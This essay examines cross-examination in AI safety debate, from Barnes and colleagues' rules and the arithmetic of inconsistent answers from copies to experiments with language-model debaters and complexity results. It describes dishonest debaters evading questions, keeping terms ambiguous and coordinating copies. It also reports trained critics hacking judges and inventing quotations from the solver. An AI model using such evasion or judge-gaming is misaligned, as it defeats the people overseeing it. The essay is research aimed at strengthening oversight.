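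In the iceberg debate, a bad question would be whether the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, because the copy would repeat the yes it gave in (3). Asking what "displacement" means would not be enough either. The copy could truthfully answer that it is the volume of water the iceberg pushes aside, which leaves "iceberg" ambiguous. A good question would be whether the air counts as part of the iceberg, because the dispute depends on that.

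A question can distinguish two readings of a claim by asking about just one of their differences. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a long computation whose states are too big to describe to the judge. The dishonest debater states where the computation starts, describes its halfway state vaguely, and claims a false final result. Only one halfway state follows from the start, and only one leads to the claimed result. Since the result is false, these two states must differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1). The honest debater asks the dishonest debater for the value of that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the honest debater attacks the second half of the computation. If it matches the state that leads to the false result, the honest debater attacks the first half.

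The number 5 and the air in the iceberg play the same role as that bit. Each is a small detail on which the readings disagree, and asking about it takes much less work than getting a full definition. The method gets harder in later rounds of the computation debate, when the dishonest debater's descriptions of the start and end of the disputed stretch are also vague. Each point may then have a huge number of possible states, and the honest debater can no longer tell from one bit which half to attack.

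### Building a stock of agreed claims

Each debater can also use cross-examination to collect claims that both sides accept, and the judge can treat those claims as true. The debaters only need to show the judge the claims they use.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might ask copies of its opponent whether these statements are true:

- A floating object displaces its own weight of water.
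- The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.
- The water in the tub rises only if the total volume below the waterline increases.

Together, these statements imply that the water doesn't spill over when the air escapes and the ice keeps floating. If the copies accept all three, the honest debater can build its argument from claims its opponent has already accepted. The dishonest debater can protect its main claim by rejecting one of the statements, but then the honest debater knows where they disagree. The honest debater can make that statement a subclaim in its own argument, and if the opponent objects to it, the next round can be about a single principle of physics instead of the whole iceberg. These questions are less risky for the honest debater, because it can accept true statements without weakening its case for a true answer.

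An explicit yes is also better evidence than silence. Under the 2019 rules, when a debate ends with no challenged objections left and rounds still available, the judge assumes that the remaining claims have no obvious objections and that any conceded objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure that these instructions are wrong, because debaters object and concede for strategic reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater gains from challenging that objection only if it is more likely to win the dispute than to win after conceding, so it might concede a point it could have defended. Asking a copy directly whether a claim is true avoids some of this guesswork, although the copy still has an incentive to help its side win.

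Agreement helps only if both debaters mean the same thing. An honest debater might accept "the iceberg's displacement increases" because more ice is now under water. The dishonest debater could then use the statement to mean that the total displacement increases, and the judge would treat it as settled. This would leave the honest debater worse off than if it had agreed to nothing. It should instead offer "the volume of ice below the waterline increases", which is true but doesn't settle whether the tub overflows.

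## When answers are inconsistent, evasive or noisy

In both worked examples, the copies gave the honest debater a definition it could use. A dishonest debater has good reasons to avoid giving one, so its copies may answer the same question differently or refuse to choose between the readings. But an honest debater's copies will sometimes contradict each other too, because language models make mistakes. The rules need to treat these mistakes differently from evasion.

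### How often ten answers conflict

Barnes told Filan that if copies choose between the meanings at random, the questioner can expose the contradiction by asking several times. Suppose a phrase has two meanings and the questioner asks ten copies, each of which independently gives the first meaning with probability p. All ten give the first meaning with probability p¹⁰ and the second with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so the chance of getting both meanings is 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰.

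| How often copies give the more common meaning | Chance that ten answers include both meanings | Chance that each meaning appears at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 89% |
| 70% | 97% | 62% |
| 90% | 65% | 7% |
| 95% | 40% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.01% |

These figures are arithmetic rather than experimental results, and so are the other probabilities below unless a source is named.

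If the copies split evenly, the questioner will almost certainly find a contradiction. If they give one meaning 99% of the time, the questioner would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of finding one. But a debater this consistent has effectively committed to the common meaning, because almost any of the ten answers will contradict the live debater if it later switches to the rare one.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. This is reasonable for copies that see the same text and pick their words at random. If the model always picks the most likely word, all ten answers will be the same, so repeating the question is pointless. The questioner could reword it, but then a different answer might reflect only the new wording.

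### The honest debater's slips

The same arithmetic works against the honest debater. If its copies misread a question or misstate a definition 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers is bad. Since the 2020 rules let the questioner choose which answer to show the judge, the dishonest debater can show only a bad one. It can also ask about other phrases. Asking twenty questions ten times each produces 200 answers, and even with an error rate of 1%, there is an 87% chance that at least one is bad.

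A single contradiction is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. If dishonest copies split evenly between two meanings and honest copies slip 5% of the time, ten answers are only about two and a half times as likely to conflict when the debater is dishonest. The judge could learn much more from the tally, because each meaning appears at least three times in 89% of cases when the debater is dishonest, but in only about 1% when it is honest. A tally such as "6 of 10 said ice only" is also short.

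Another remedy is to treat the most common answer as the debater's commitment. If each of an honest debater's ten copies has a 5% chance of slipping, the chance that six or more slip is less than one in 300,000. The judge should also see the vote counts, because the majority answer alone would hide a six-to-four split. The software running the debate should count the answers, because a questioner could otherwise run several batches of ten and report the most favorable one.

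Theoretical versions of debate also rely on repetition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgements as partly random and note that repeating the whole protocol and taking the majority outcome makes the verdict more reliable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines one of their protocols, in which a debater states the probability that the next bit of a computation will be 1. If the other debater disputes this, the verifier draws its own samples and rejects the stated probability only if it differs from the sample average by at least a set tolerance. For a computation with a sensitivity of 1 (on the paper's measure of how much small errors affect the result), the tolerance is 1/600 and the verifier needs tens of millions of samples. Ten answers are enough to distinguish an even split from an occasional slip, but too few to distinguish a 5% slip rate from a 10% one.

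Any tolerance also lets small biases through. The paper shows that a debater can skew its figures slightly in round after round and still win. As a partial remedy, it proposes a sliding-window check for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. The equivalent in cross-examination would be a running tally of disagreements over the whole debate, which might reveal a debater whose copies disagree a little on every question.

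Some disagreement between a debater's copies reflects real uncertainty. If an honest debater is 70% sure of a claim and its copies say yes 70% of the time, ten answers will conflict 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities, so every copy could answer "70%". But this requires a different way of scoring, because counting only wins rewards overconfidence. In their example, the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater looks slightly better.

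Barnes and Christiano's solution is to score the debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. Under a logarithmic rule, for instance, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The honest debater then averages −0.10 and the dishonest one −0.18, because the dishonest debater loses 9.2 points when the claim is false, while the honest one loses only 3.9.

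### Why a contradiction can decide the debate

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A judge who doesn't understand the physics can therefore decide a physics question if an exhibit shows that one debater lied. But the assumption also makes careless answers dangerous, because a judge who expects perfect honesty may mistake them for lies.

The researchers know that this assumption can be false, but they argue that it only has to give the debaters the right incentives. If a judge working on this assumption prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater facing an honest opponent does worse by switching to dishonesty. This holds however the judge rules when both debaters lie.

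Training is harder, because it may start with two debaters that are both partly dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worry that the judge might reliably reward complete honesty but not a reduction in dishonesty. Reinforcement learning improves a model in small steps, so it would then have no gradient towards honesty. A commenter on their write-up thought a gradient might exist anyway, because the debater that lies more blatantly will, on average, tell its first catchable lie sooner.

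Suppose one debater tells a catchable lie in 20% of its answers and the other in 5%, and both answer one question per round. In the first round with a lie, only the worse liar lies 79% of the time, only the better one lies 17% of the time, and both lie 4% of the time. The first lie is therefore a noisy signal, but it usually identifies the worse liar. The commenter added that much depends on how judges treat irrelevant points, since a debater trapped on one point will start arguing that it doesn't matter.

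Assuming that one debater is perfectly honest can also lead a judge to reward a wrong answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model called Alice solves a maths problem and a critic called Bob attacks the solution. The researchers consider the method to be working correctly even when Bob lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. Suppose Alice's solution contains a subtle error, but Bob misses it and invents a different one. If Alice shows that Bob's error is made up, a judge who makes this assumption will side with her and reward the wrong solution.

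Training can still work without an honest critic. In that study, debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit the length of Bob's visible output, because in preliminary experiments without the limit, Bob hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed.

Exposing a contradiction also has no effect if the judge ignores it. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports a similar experiment on competition maths, with a weaker model as the judge. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its last turn. The judge saw both statements but still rejected more and more correct solutions. The accuracy of the solutions kept rising, though the published curves come from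 a single random seed. Neither this experiment nor the one with Alice and Bob used cross-examination, but any judge that sees exhibits will need to learn, or be told, to hold contradictions against the debater who made them.

A debater assigned the true answer may still be lying, because it may not believe that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) makes this point, defining lying as asserting something one believes to be false. In experiments on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. If a model defends a true answer it doesn't believe, its copies might state their real view under questioning and contradict the correct side.

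### When a copy refuses to choose

In the iceberg debate, the copy can answer ice alone or ice and air. Barnes and colleagues also consider a third case, where the copy refuses to answer or says neither option is right. They hope the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy still won't answer, present a quotation showing that it is being evasive.

Rephrasing is the right first step because a copy can honestly answer "neither", for instance if it meant the displacement caused by the ice's weight. Some true-or-false questions also can't be answered as worded. Barnes and Christiano give the example of asking whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. Their later rules therefore ask the judge which of two answers to a question is better, instead of whether a claim is true.

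Asking several copies of a debater the same question helps if the debater evades only some of the time. If each copy dodges 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will answer. If each dodges 99% of the time, the chance falls to 10%. Training could well produce a debater that nearly always dodges, so the rules need a penalty for not answering.

Barnes and colleagues suggest penalizing the debater by barring it from using the claim. If the honest debater asks whether C is true and the copy says that C is "framed in the wrong way", the opponent shouldn't be able to rely on C later, because the honest debater can show the reply. This works when the copy won't affirm C at all, but it doesn't deal with the original ambiguity. If asked whether the iceberg's displacement increases, a dishonest copy will say yes, but it won't say whether the air counts.

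The bar would therefore have to cover the phrase as well as the claim. A debater that won't say whether the air counts shouldn't be able to use "the iceberg's displacement" in a step where the answer matters. A stricter rule would let the questioner choose the reading, but a dishonest questioner could then offer two bad options and impose one. To protect honest debaters, a copy should also be able to reply that its argument works on either reading. This reply commits the debater to defending the argument on both readings instead of just one. In the iceberg debate the reply is false, and the honest debater can pick whichever reading makes its objection easiest to explain.

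Paraphrase is harder to stop. After losing the use of "displacement", the dishonest debater could write that the iceberg "takes up more room in the water". The honest debater can question a copy about the new phrase too, but each paraphrase requires another question and possibly another exhibit. Barnes and colleagues accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination, but they argue that a debater must eventually say something specific to support its case. That is plausible in a short debate about icebergs, where a false conclusion has to rest on a particular quantity. However, they don't report a test against debaters who practised evasion.

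### Differences that don't matter

Free-text answers are hard to tally when they differ only in wording, like "dog" and "canine". The questioner can check whether two answers agree by asking fresh copies, yes or no, whether each is correct. If the copies accept both, the answers may not contradict each other.

Copies can also disagree about something that makes no difference to the argument. In the prime debate, there are 4 primes between 10 and 20 whether or not the range includes its endpoints. An honest debater might never have decided whether to include them, and if its copies split evenly, ten answers would almost certainly conflict. A tally of those answers couldn't distinguish this debater from a dishonest one keeping two meanings open.

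Substituting each answer into the argument distinguishes these cases. The honest debater's count is 4 on every reading, so the disagreement is harmless. In the X1/X2 argument, each reading makes one of the steps fail. A debater accused of inconsistency could therefore be allowed to show that its argument holds with either answer. This would also deal with many of the obscure questions on which honest copies might disagree, since an answer the argument doesn't use can't make it fail. The judge may need help checking the substitution, in which case the debaters could debate it in the next round. A dishonest debater will also claim that its contradiction is harmless, but it would have to defend the argument on a reading that its opponent chooses.

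### Coordination between copies

Copies that can't communicate may still give matching answers, because they are the same model and can reason their way to the same conclusion. Each could predict which half of the argument the opponent will attack, then choose the meaning that protects that half. But the honest debater is another copy of the same model, so it can follow the same reasoning and attack the other half, which the dishonest debater would want to anticipate.

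Barnes and colleagues say the difficulty is being unpredictable to one copy of yourself while coordinating with others. They suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Team-mates must make the same move or their team loses, but they can't coordinate in secret from the other team.

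Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the game is a draw if both teams fail to match. The players can try the following:

- **Always play rock.** The team always matches, but its opponents can predict this and play paper, so it scores −1.
- **Each pick a move at random.** The opponents can't predict the moves, but the team-mates match only a third of the time. If the opponents always play rock, they win the two thirds of games in which the random team fails to match. The other games even out, which gives the opponents an average score of 2/3.
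- **Favour some moves over others.** The team still sometimes fails to match, and opponents who always make the same move win those games. For the games in which the team does match, at least one of the three moves breaks even or better against it, because the average scores of the three moves add up to zero.

Whatever strategy either team uses, the other can therefore find a reply with an average score above zero. Both teams can't average above zero in the same game, so at least one always has a reason to change its strategy, and there is no equilibrium.

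This conclusion depends on a team being able to change both players' behaviour together. If each player could change only its own move, random play by all four would be an equilibrium, because a player whose team-mate picks at random matches a third of the time, whatever it picks. Training changes all copies of a debater together because they share the same weights, so the version without an equilibrium is the relevant one. The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary two-player zero-sum games, but *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) treats games between imperfectly coordinated teams as a separate class.

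A shared secret would restore the equilibrium. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) explain that team-mates who can't communicate can still use a common signal, such as a clock, to generate the same random choice. If the other team couldn't reproduce that choice, the members of each team could always match each other and still be unpredictable to their opponents. In cross-examination, a shared random seed would let all the copies settle on X1 or all settle on X2. An honest debater relying on prediction might then follow the wrong branch, but one that asks before objecting would learn which meaning the copies chose. A copy could also use a clock to tell how much time has passed since its statement, and so estimate how far the debate has gone. It would be safer to give each copy its own random seed and show it the time of its original statement.

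Barnes and colleagues worry that a game without an equilibrium could produce strange or unstable behaviour in training. The debaters might keep changing strategy in response to each other without either becoming more honest. But if the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy, two honest debaters are in equilibrium, since either would win less often by lying. The lack of an equilibrium is therefore mainly a problem before both debaters have learned to be honest, or when experimenters assign one debater the false answer.

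### Forcing a draw

A dishonest debater that can't win may try to confuse the judge enough to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination might create new ways to force one.

A dishonest debater caught in a contradiction could exploit noise by finding one in the honest debater's answers too. Suppose the honest debater has shown the judge a decisive contradiction, but its own copies give a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the dishonest debater asks those copies about five phrases, ten times each, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The judge then has evidence against both debaters and can no longer assume that one of them is perfectly honest. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, the dishonest debater wins 46%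 of debates it should have lost. If the judge counts a contradiction only when each meaning appears at least three times in ten answers, that falls to about 3%.

A dishonest debater can also stall by returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano found that if a random choice decides which debater picks the next topic, the dishonest one can do this whenever it is chosen, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can assess. Under their later rule, a debater must give up part of its score to choose the topic, so repeatedly returning to the same question lowers its score. The debate ends if neither debater is willing to give up points, and if both are, a random draw decides which one chooses.

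These payments could also help a debater answer a late exhibit. In a discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a commenter recommended them against critics who save their best argument for the last turn, since the other debater could pay for another round to reply. An honest debater facing a misleading quotation in the final round could likewise pay for an extra round to show the full tally.

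Some questions should end in a draw. A commenter on the 2020 write-up suggested allowing ties on questions such as whether viruses are alive, where the definition is too vague for either answer to be right. But a dishonest debater could then aim for a tie by persuading the judge that a clear question is vague. The rules would have to make any debater who claims a question is vague prove it, for instance by naming two reasonable readings that lead to different answers.

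## Trials with people and with language models

A person questioned in round 3 about an ambiguous sentence they wrote in round 1 remembers every objection made since, and can't be returned to their earlier state. Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote two substitutes for a debater's earlier copy in their human trials. One rewinds the debate when an answer comes as a surprise, and the other puts the question to a team-mate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

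### Rewinding the debate

Barnes and colleagues call the rewinding method good-faith backtracking. It works like this:

1. A debater asks what its opponent meant by an earlier statement.
2. If the answer isn't the one the questioner expected, both debaters go back to the round in which the statement appeared.
3. The opponent confirms how it will answer the question from now on.
4. They replay the debate from that round, and the questioner can make different moves.

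Suppose the honest debater in the iceberg debate expects "the iceberg's displacement" to mean only the ice, and attacks the step from displacement to spilling. Two rounds later it asks about the phrase, and the opponent says that the air counts too. The debaters rewind to the round with the original argument, the opponent confirms that the air counts, and the honest debater instead attacks the claim that the displacement increases. When a debate ends without a rewind, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which is equivalent to both sides committing to those answers at the start.

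A debater who expects to lose could rewind forever, so the method depends on good faith. It also requires debaters to tell each other enough to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to discuss in advance how they meant to answer, and let a surprised debater change its own answers as well as its choice of objection.

Backtracking holds a debater to a definition, but it doesn't produce a contradiction that the opponent can use. If copies of a language model disagree, the opponent can show the judge the disagreement, whereas a person who changes an answer only causes a replay. Trials with backtracking can therefore show whether an honest debater is able to use a definition once it has one, but not how often a dishonest debater would refuse to give one or how often an honest debater's copies would contradict each other by mistake.

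### Asking a team-mate

The team-mate method relies on the threat of losing instead of good faith. One member of each team debates while the partners wait outside the room. The debaters can add notes explaining what they mean, which both debaters can read but the judge can't. A questioner who suspects that an answer was tailored to later events can issue a challenge. The respondent's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The questioner's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the respondent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the questioner's team.

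If the respondent changed its meaning to suit the debate, the two answers should differ predictably, and the guesser should do much better than chance. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this method when they published it, and they expected it to have problems.

A commenter on their write-up soon found flaws in the challenge rule. Someone guessing blindly is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge would raise its chance of winning to 50%. A challenge also passes information to the questioner's partner, who gets to read the later rounds. A debater who has left two meanings open could issue a challenge just to let its partner know which one it now needs. Limiting each debate to one challenge would make this worse, since the dishonest team could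 use it up before the honest team had a reason to.

The commenter also asked what would happen if the answers differed only in style. This could be a serious flaw, because the guesser has just read several rounds of the respondent's prose. A guesser who recognizes that prose can pick out the partner's answer even when both answers mean the same thing, and an honest team would then lose.

A reply in the same discussion accepted that blind guessing was a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success. It proposed using yes-or-no questions and letting the questioner win if the respondent and its partner disagree. Nobody has to guess, and the questioner's partner can stay outside, which stops the leak and leaves that partner available if the other team issues a challenge later. But if two honest people answer an obscure question on a hunch, they will disagree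 about half the time, so a dishonest questioner could again win about half of its baseless challenges. A pair can avoid disagreeing by always saying yes, but the questioner can word the question so that a yes supports its own argument.

Barnes and Christiano's later description leaves out the guessing. The team-mate reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers the opponent's questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, and it is the closest human equivalent to questioning a copy of the debater. But the team-mate is a different person, so a badly written note can produce the same mismatch as a deliberate dodge.

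### What the human trials found

The physics problems could be ambiguous too. Debaters were sometimes unsure which answer was correct or which simplifications the problem allowed. Barnes and Christiano saw this mostly as a side effect of their set-up and didn't want the debates to turn into arguments about it. They therefore gave the question-definer the final word on what the original problem meant, and used cross-examination to establish what a debater meant. The question-definer didn't see the answer, but could read other problems from the same collection to learn their usual assumptions, and had to know about as much physics as a judge.

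Workers hired online to judge the debates gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they read inattentively or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate problems would be hard for them.

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and describe it as promising in several examples. Neither their write-up nor the December 2020 update gives a win rate with or without cross-examination, or reports whether judges reached the target of 90% accuracy.

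The team's way of working explains the missing figures. The researchers ran debates mostly among themselves, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules and tried again. They planned to run more debates only once a set of rules worked reliably. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. Playing both sides is a good way to find flaws in the rules, because the honest debater then knows everything the dishonest one knows, as the theory assumes. But it can't show how well an honest debater copes with an opponent whose answers it has to guess. By the end of 2020 the team had turned to obfuscated arguments, which it had no rule to prevent.

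*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study with human debaters, describes the OpenAI trials as small-scale experiments on tricky questions, meant to explore the limits of optimal debate. The trials' evidence for this rule is the judgement of people who had watched many debates go wrong and thought it helped. Their judgement is a good reason to test the rule, but it doesn't show how much the rule helps or how often it fails.

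### Debates between language models

Early experiments with language models mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long text, while the judge saw only short, verified quotations from it. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, short debates between people on such texts did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022. A 2023 study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, results were positive when the judge lacked the text and more mixed when the judge had it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first significant gain from training models to debate, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts at about 4%.

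The OpenAI team had tried reading comprehension in 2019 and preferred physics, partly because physics problems use concepts that are unfamiliar to the judge. Debaters can quote a passage the judge hasn't seen, but they have to explain an unfamiliar concept, and their explanations become ambiguous when they have very little space. Reading comprehension therefore produces less of the ambiguity that cross-examination is meant to fix.

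More recent experiments give the judge the whole problem and rely on the debaters being more capable than the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps a weaker model judge solutions. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict the effects of debate training using little compute. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports full training runs.

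| Experiment | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | A model solves a logic, maths or coding problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Nobody is trained. | Compared with hearing only the solver, debate raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in five of eight tests. The other three showed no clear change. |
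| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scores the results, and the researchers select the most successful. | Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions. Selecting the critiques that worked best on the judge made no significant difference. |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trains as both solver and critic on competition-style maths. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. | Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. |

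Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for accepting correct solutions and one for rejecting wrong ones. It stops a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with a solver that is usually right.

None of these experiments tests cross-examination, because no one asks an earlier copy of a debater what it meant. The critics write critiques, and any reply comes from a solver that has read the critiques.

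Arcadia Alignment's experiment had some of what cross-examination needs. Its 50 critiques of a solution came from separate runs of one model that had seen the same text, as the answers of ten copies would. But the researchers looked for the critiques that most lowered the judge's score, and didn't check whether the critiques contradicted each other. Their method took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per problem. Asking ten copies one question takes only ten calls with short answers, so cost is unlikely to be the reason no one has tested cross-examination.

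*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also comments on the experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to approve a solution and then condemn it. The DeepMind researchers note that the maths problems in that experiment were easier than their own, and that the model could already solve most of them before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning.

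### What these experiments imply for exhibits

An exhibit reaches the judge after the opening arguments, so it matters whether judges use later arguments. Judges mostly didn't in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where debates with rebuttals did no better than debates that stopped after the critic's opening statement. Google's rebuttal round gave no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped after the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

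Cross-examination may still help despite these mixed results, because the answers also help the honest debater choose its objection before the judge reads anything. But the results suggest that showing a judge more text is not enough. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often just followed the critic. In one pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop may be because the problems critics get wrong are harder. Still, a judge that accepts a critic's claim without checking it might also accept a misleading exhibit.

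A further experiment by the Google team is relevant to the problem cross-examination addresses. When the researchers trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the correct answers, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. The critic could evidently learn to recognize wrong solutions but had difficulty getting the judge to agree. A judge might recognize a contradiction between two short answers more easily than an error in a long derivation, but the experiment did not test this.

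In the main debate runs, which rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution, critics behaved in ways that some of the 2019 rules would address. They learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether its numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. A question-definer could have settled such points quickly. With the weakened judge, critics routinely made up quotations from the solver. They couldn't do this if the software copied each exhibit directly from the record, as the 2019 rules do for references to earlier text.

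The choice of tasks limits all of this evidence. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles have answers that researchers can check automatically, but they also use terms with fairly fixed meanings. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident in 2020 that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they chose physics to study fuzzier reasoning. A debater has less room to shift the meaning of "prime" than of "displacement", so even a direct test of cross-examination on mathematics, code or logic puzzles could underestimate its value.

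### Questioning a model to see if it is consistent

*LM vs LM: Detecting Factual Errors via Cross Examination* (2023) tests a related idea outside debate. One language model questions another about a factual claim the second has made and looks for answers that conflict with it, on the theory that a model that has made a false claim is likely to contradict it elsewhere.

This procedure is also meant to expose inconsistency through questioning, but its questions form a continuing conversation, so a model that wanted to protect its claim could adjust each answer to fit the ones before. In a debate, the copy being cross-examined has no record of the main exchange and can't fit its answers to it. The examiner also wants to know whether a claim is true, while an honest debater usually knows that already and wants to find out which step of the argument to attack. Success at catching factual errors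 therefore wouldn't show that questioning copies can hold a debater to one definition when it is deliberately leaving a term ambiguous between two meanings.

A direct test would need debates in which that tactic works, such as the iceberg problem with strict character limits. Researchers could run each debate under three conditions: no questions, questions to the live opponent, and questions to copies made before the objection. Comparing the last two would show whether removing the later context matters or asking for a definition is enough. Researchers should measure the judge's accuracy separately for debates where an exhibit appeared and debates where the answers only guided the choice of objection.

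### Borrowing from competitive debate

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes adapting cross-examination from American policy debate, in which two teams of two compete. Each speaker gives an opening speech, called a constructive, and later a rebuttal, which can't include new arguments. After each constructive, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. The author, a former competitor, was responding to a 2026 presentation by Lennie Wells and a colleague, *Building an Empirical Science of AI Debate*, in which critics gained an advantage by saving their best argument for the last turn. The ban on new arguments in rebuttals is meant to prevent this, and the questioning is meant to expose errors, deception and bad citations.

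Policy debaters answer questions live, so they remember everything they have heard. The questioner still gets some of the benefit of questioning a copy of the speaker, because the questions come straight after the speech, before the other side has replied to it. A speaker who has to define a term at that point doesn't yet know what the other side will attack. But the speaker, like any live opponent, can plan the next speech around the question.

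David Africa, a former champion in other debating formats, replied that we can learn more from human competitions about how debate fails than about its potential. Debaters learn to speak very fast or to misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and he had seen something similar in a few experiments with AI debaters. He also warned that additional roles and rules could make self-play less useful and harder to analyse theoretically, so each would need a good justification. The author accepted that the format might go wrong in self-play, but suggested comparing it with a simpler one.

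Ethan Elasky, who also debated competitively, agreed with Africa. He thinks the formats under the most competitive pressure have degenerated into games where debaters often ignore the official topic. He added that human debaters must present their whole case in their opening speeches, while in theoretical versions of debate the arguments are far too large for anyone to write out. After publishing the proposal, its author came across the 2020 work by Barnes and her colleagues and suggested returning to it with models that can now reason at length.

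## Why separate copies bind a debater: the complexity results

No published trial has measured how much questioning separate copies helps. The main evidence that it should help comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power.

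### PSPACE and NEXP

Irving and colleagues studied debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The debaters have no time limit and always make their best move. In this model, debate settles a problem if the debater with the right answer can always win.

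PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in a board game on an n × n board, if the rules end the game after a polynomial number of moves. Trying every line of play may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store one line at a time.

Debate without cross-examination settles exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win a debate by trying every possible sequence of statements and backtracking at the end of each. This takes only enough memory to hold one transcript, which has to be short enough for the judge to read.

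NEXP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. For example, suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. The problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The natural proof of a "yes" is the colouring, a list of about 10³⁰ colours. A computer can quickly translate any problem in NEXP into a colouring question of this kind, so a method that settles these questions settles the whole class. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this.

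### Why copies can't improvise a colouring

Suppose the network has no valid colouring, but the dishonest debater claims it has one. The honest debater can pick two joined points and ask for their colours. A live opponent who hears both questions names two different colours. It can do this for any pair, even though no single colouring fits all the answers it would give. This is the X1/X2 tactic with an enormous number of branches, and the judge sees only one of them.

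Now suppose the honest debater puts each question to a separate copy. Each copy sees only the point it is asked to colour, so its answer can't depend on which neighbour another copy is asked about. The answers to all possible questions therefore form a fixed table with one colour for each point. Since no valid colouring exists, the table must give the same colour to at least one pair of joined points. The honest debater asks about that pair and shows the judge that the colours match.

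The dishonest debater can still be caught if its copies answer at random. For each point, there is some colour that the copies give at least a third of the time, and the honest debater can treat that colour as the table's entry. If two joined points have the same entry and the honest debater asks ten copies about each, there is at least a 97% chance that the colour turns up for both points. A debater with a true claim can answer these questions consistently, because all its copies can work out the same valid colouring, for instance the first in alphabetical order, and answer from that.

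This also explains how debate gets past PSPACE. A program that tries every possible debate can let a live debater answer differently on each branch, but a copy must answer a question the same way on every branch where it comes up. The program would have to store all those answers, and there could be 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

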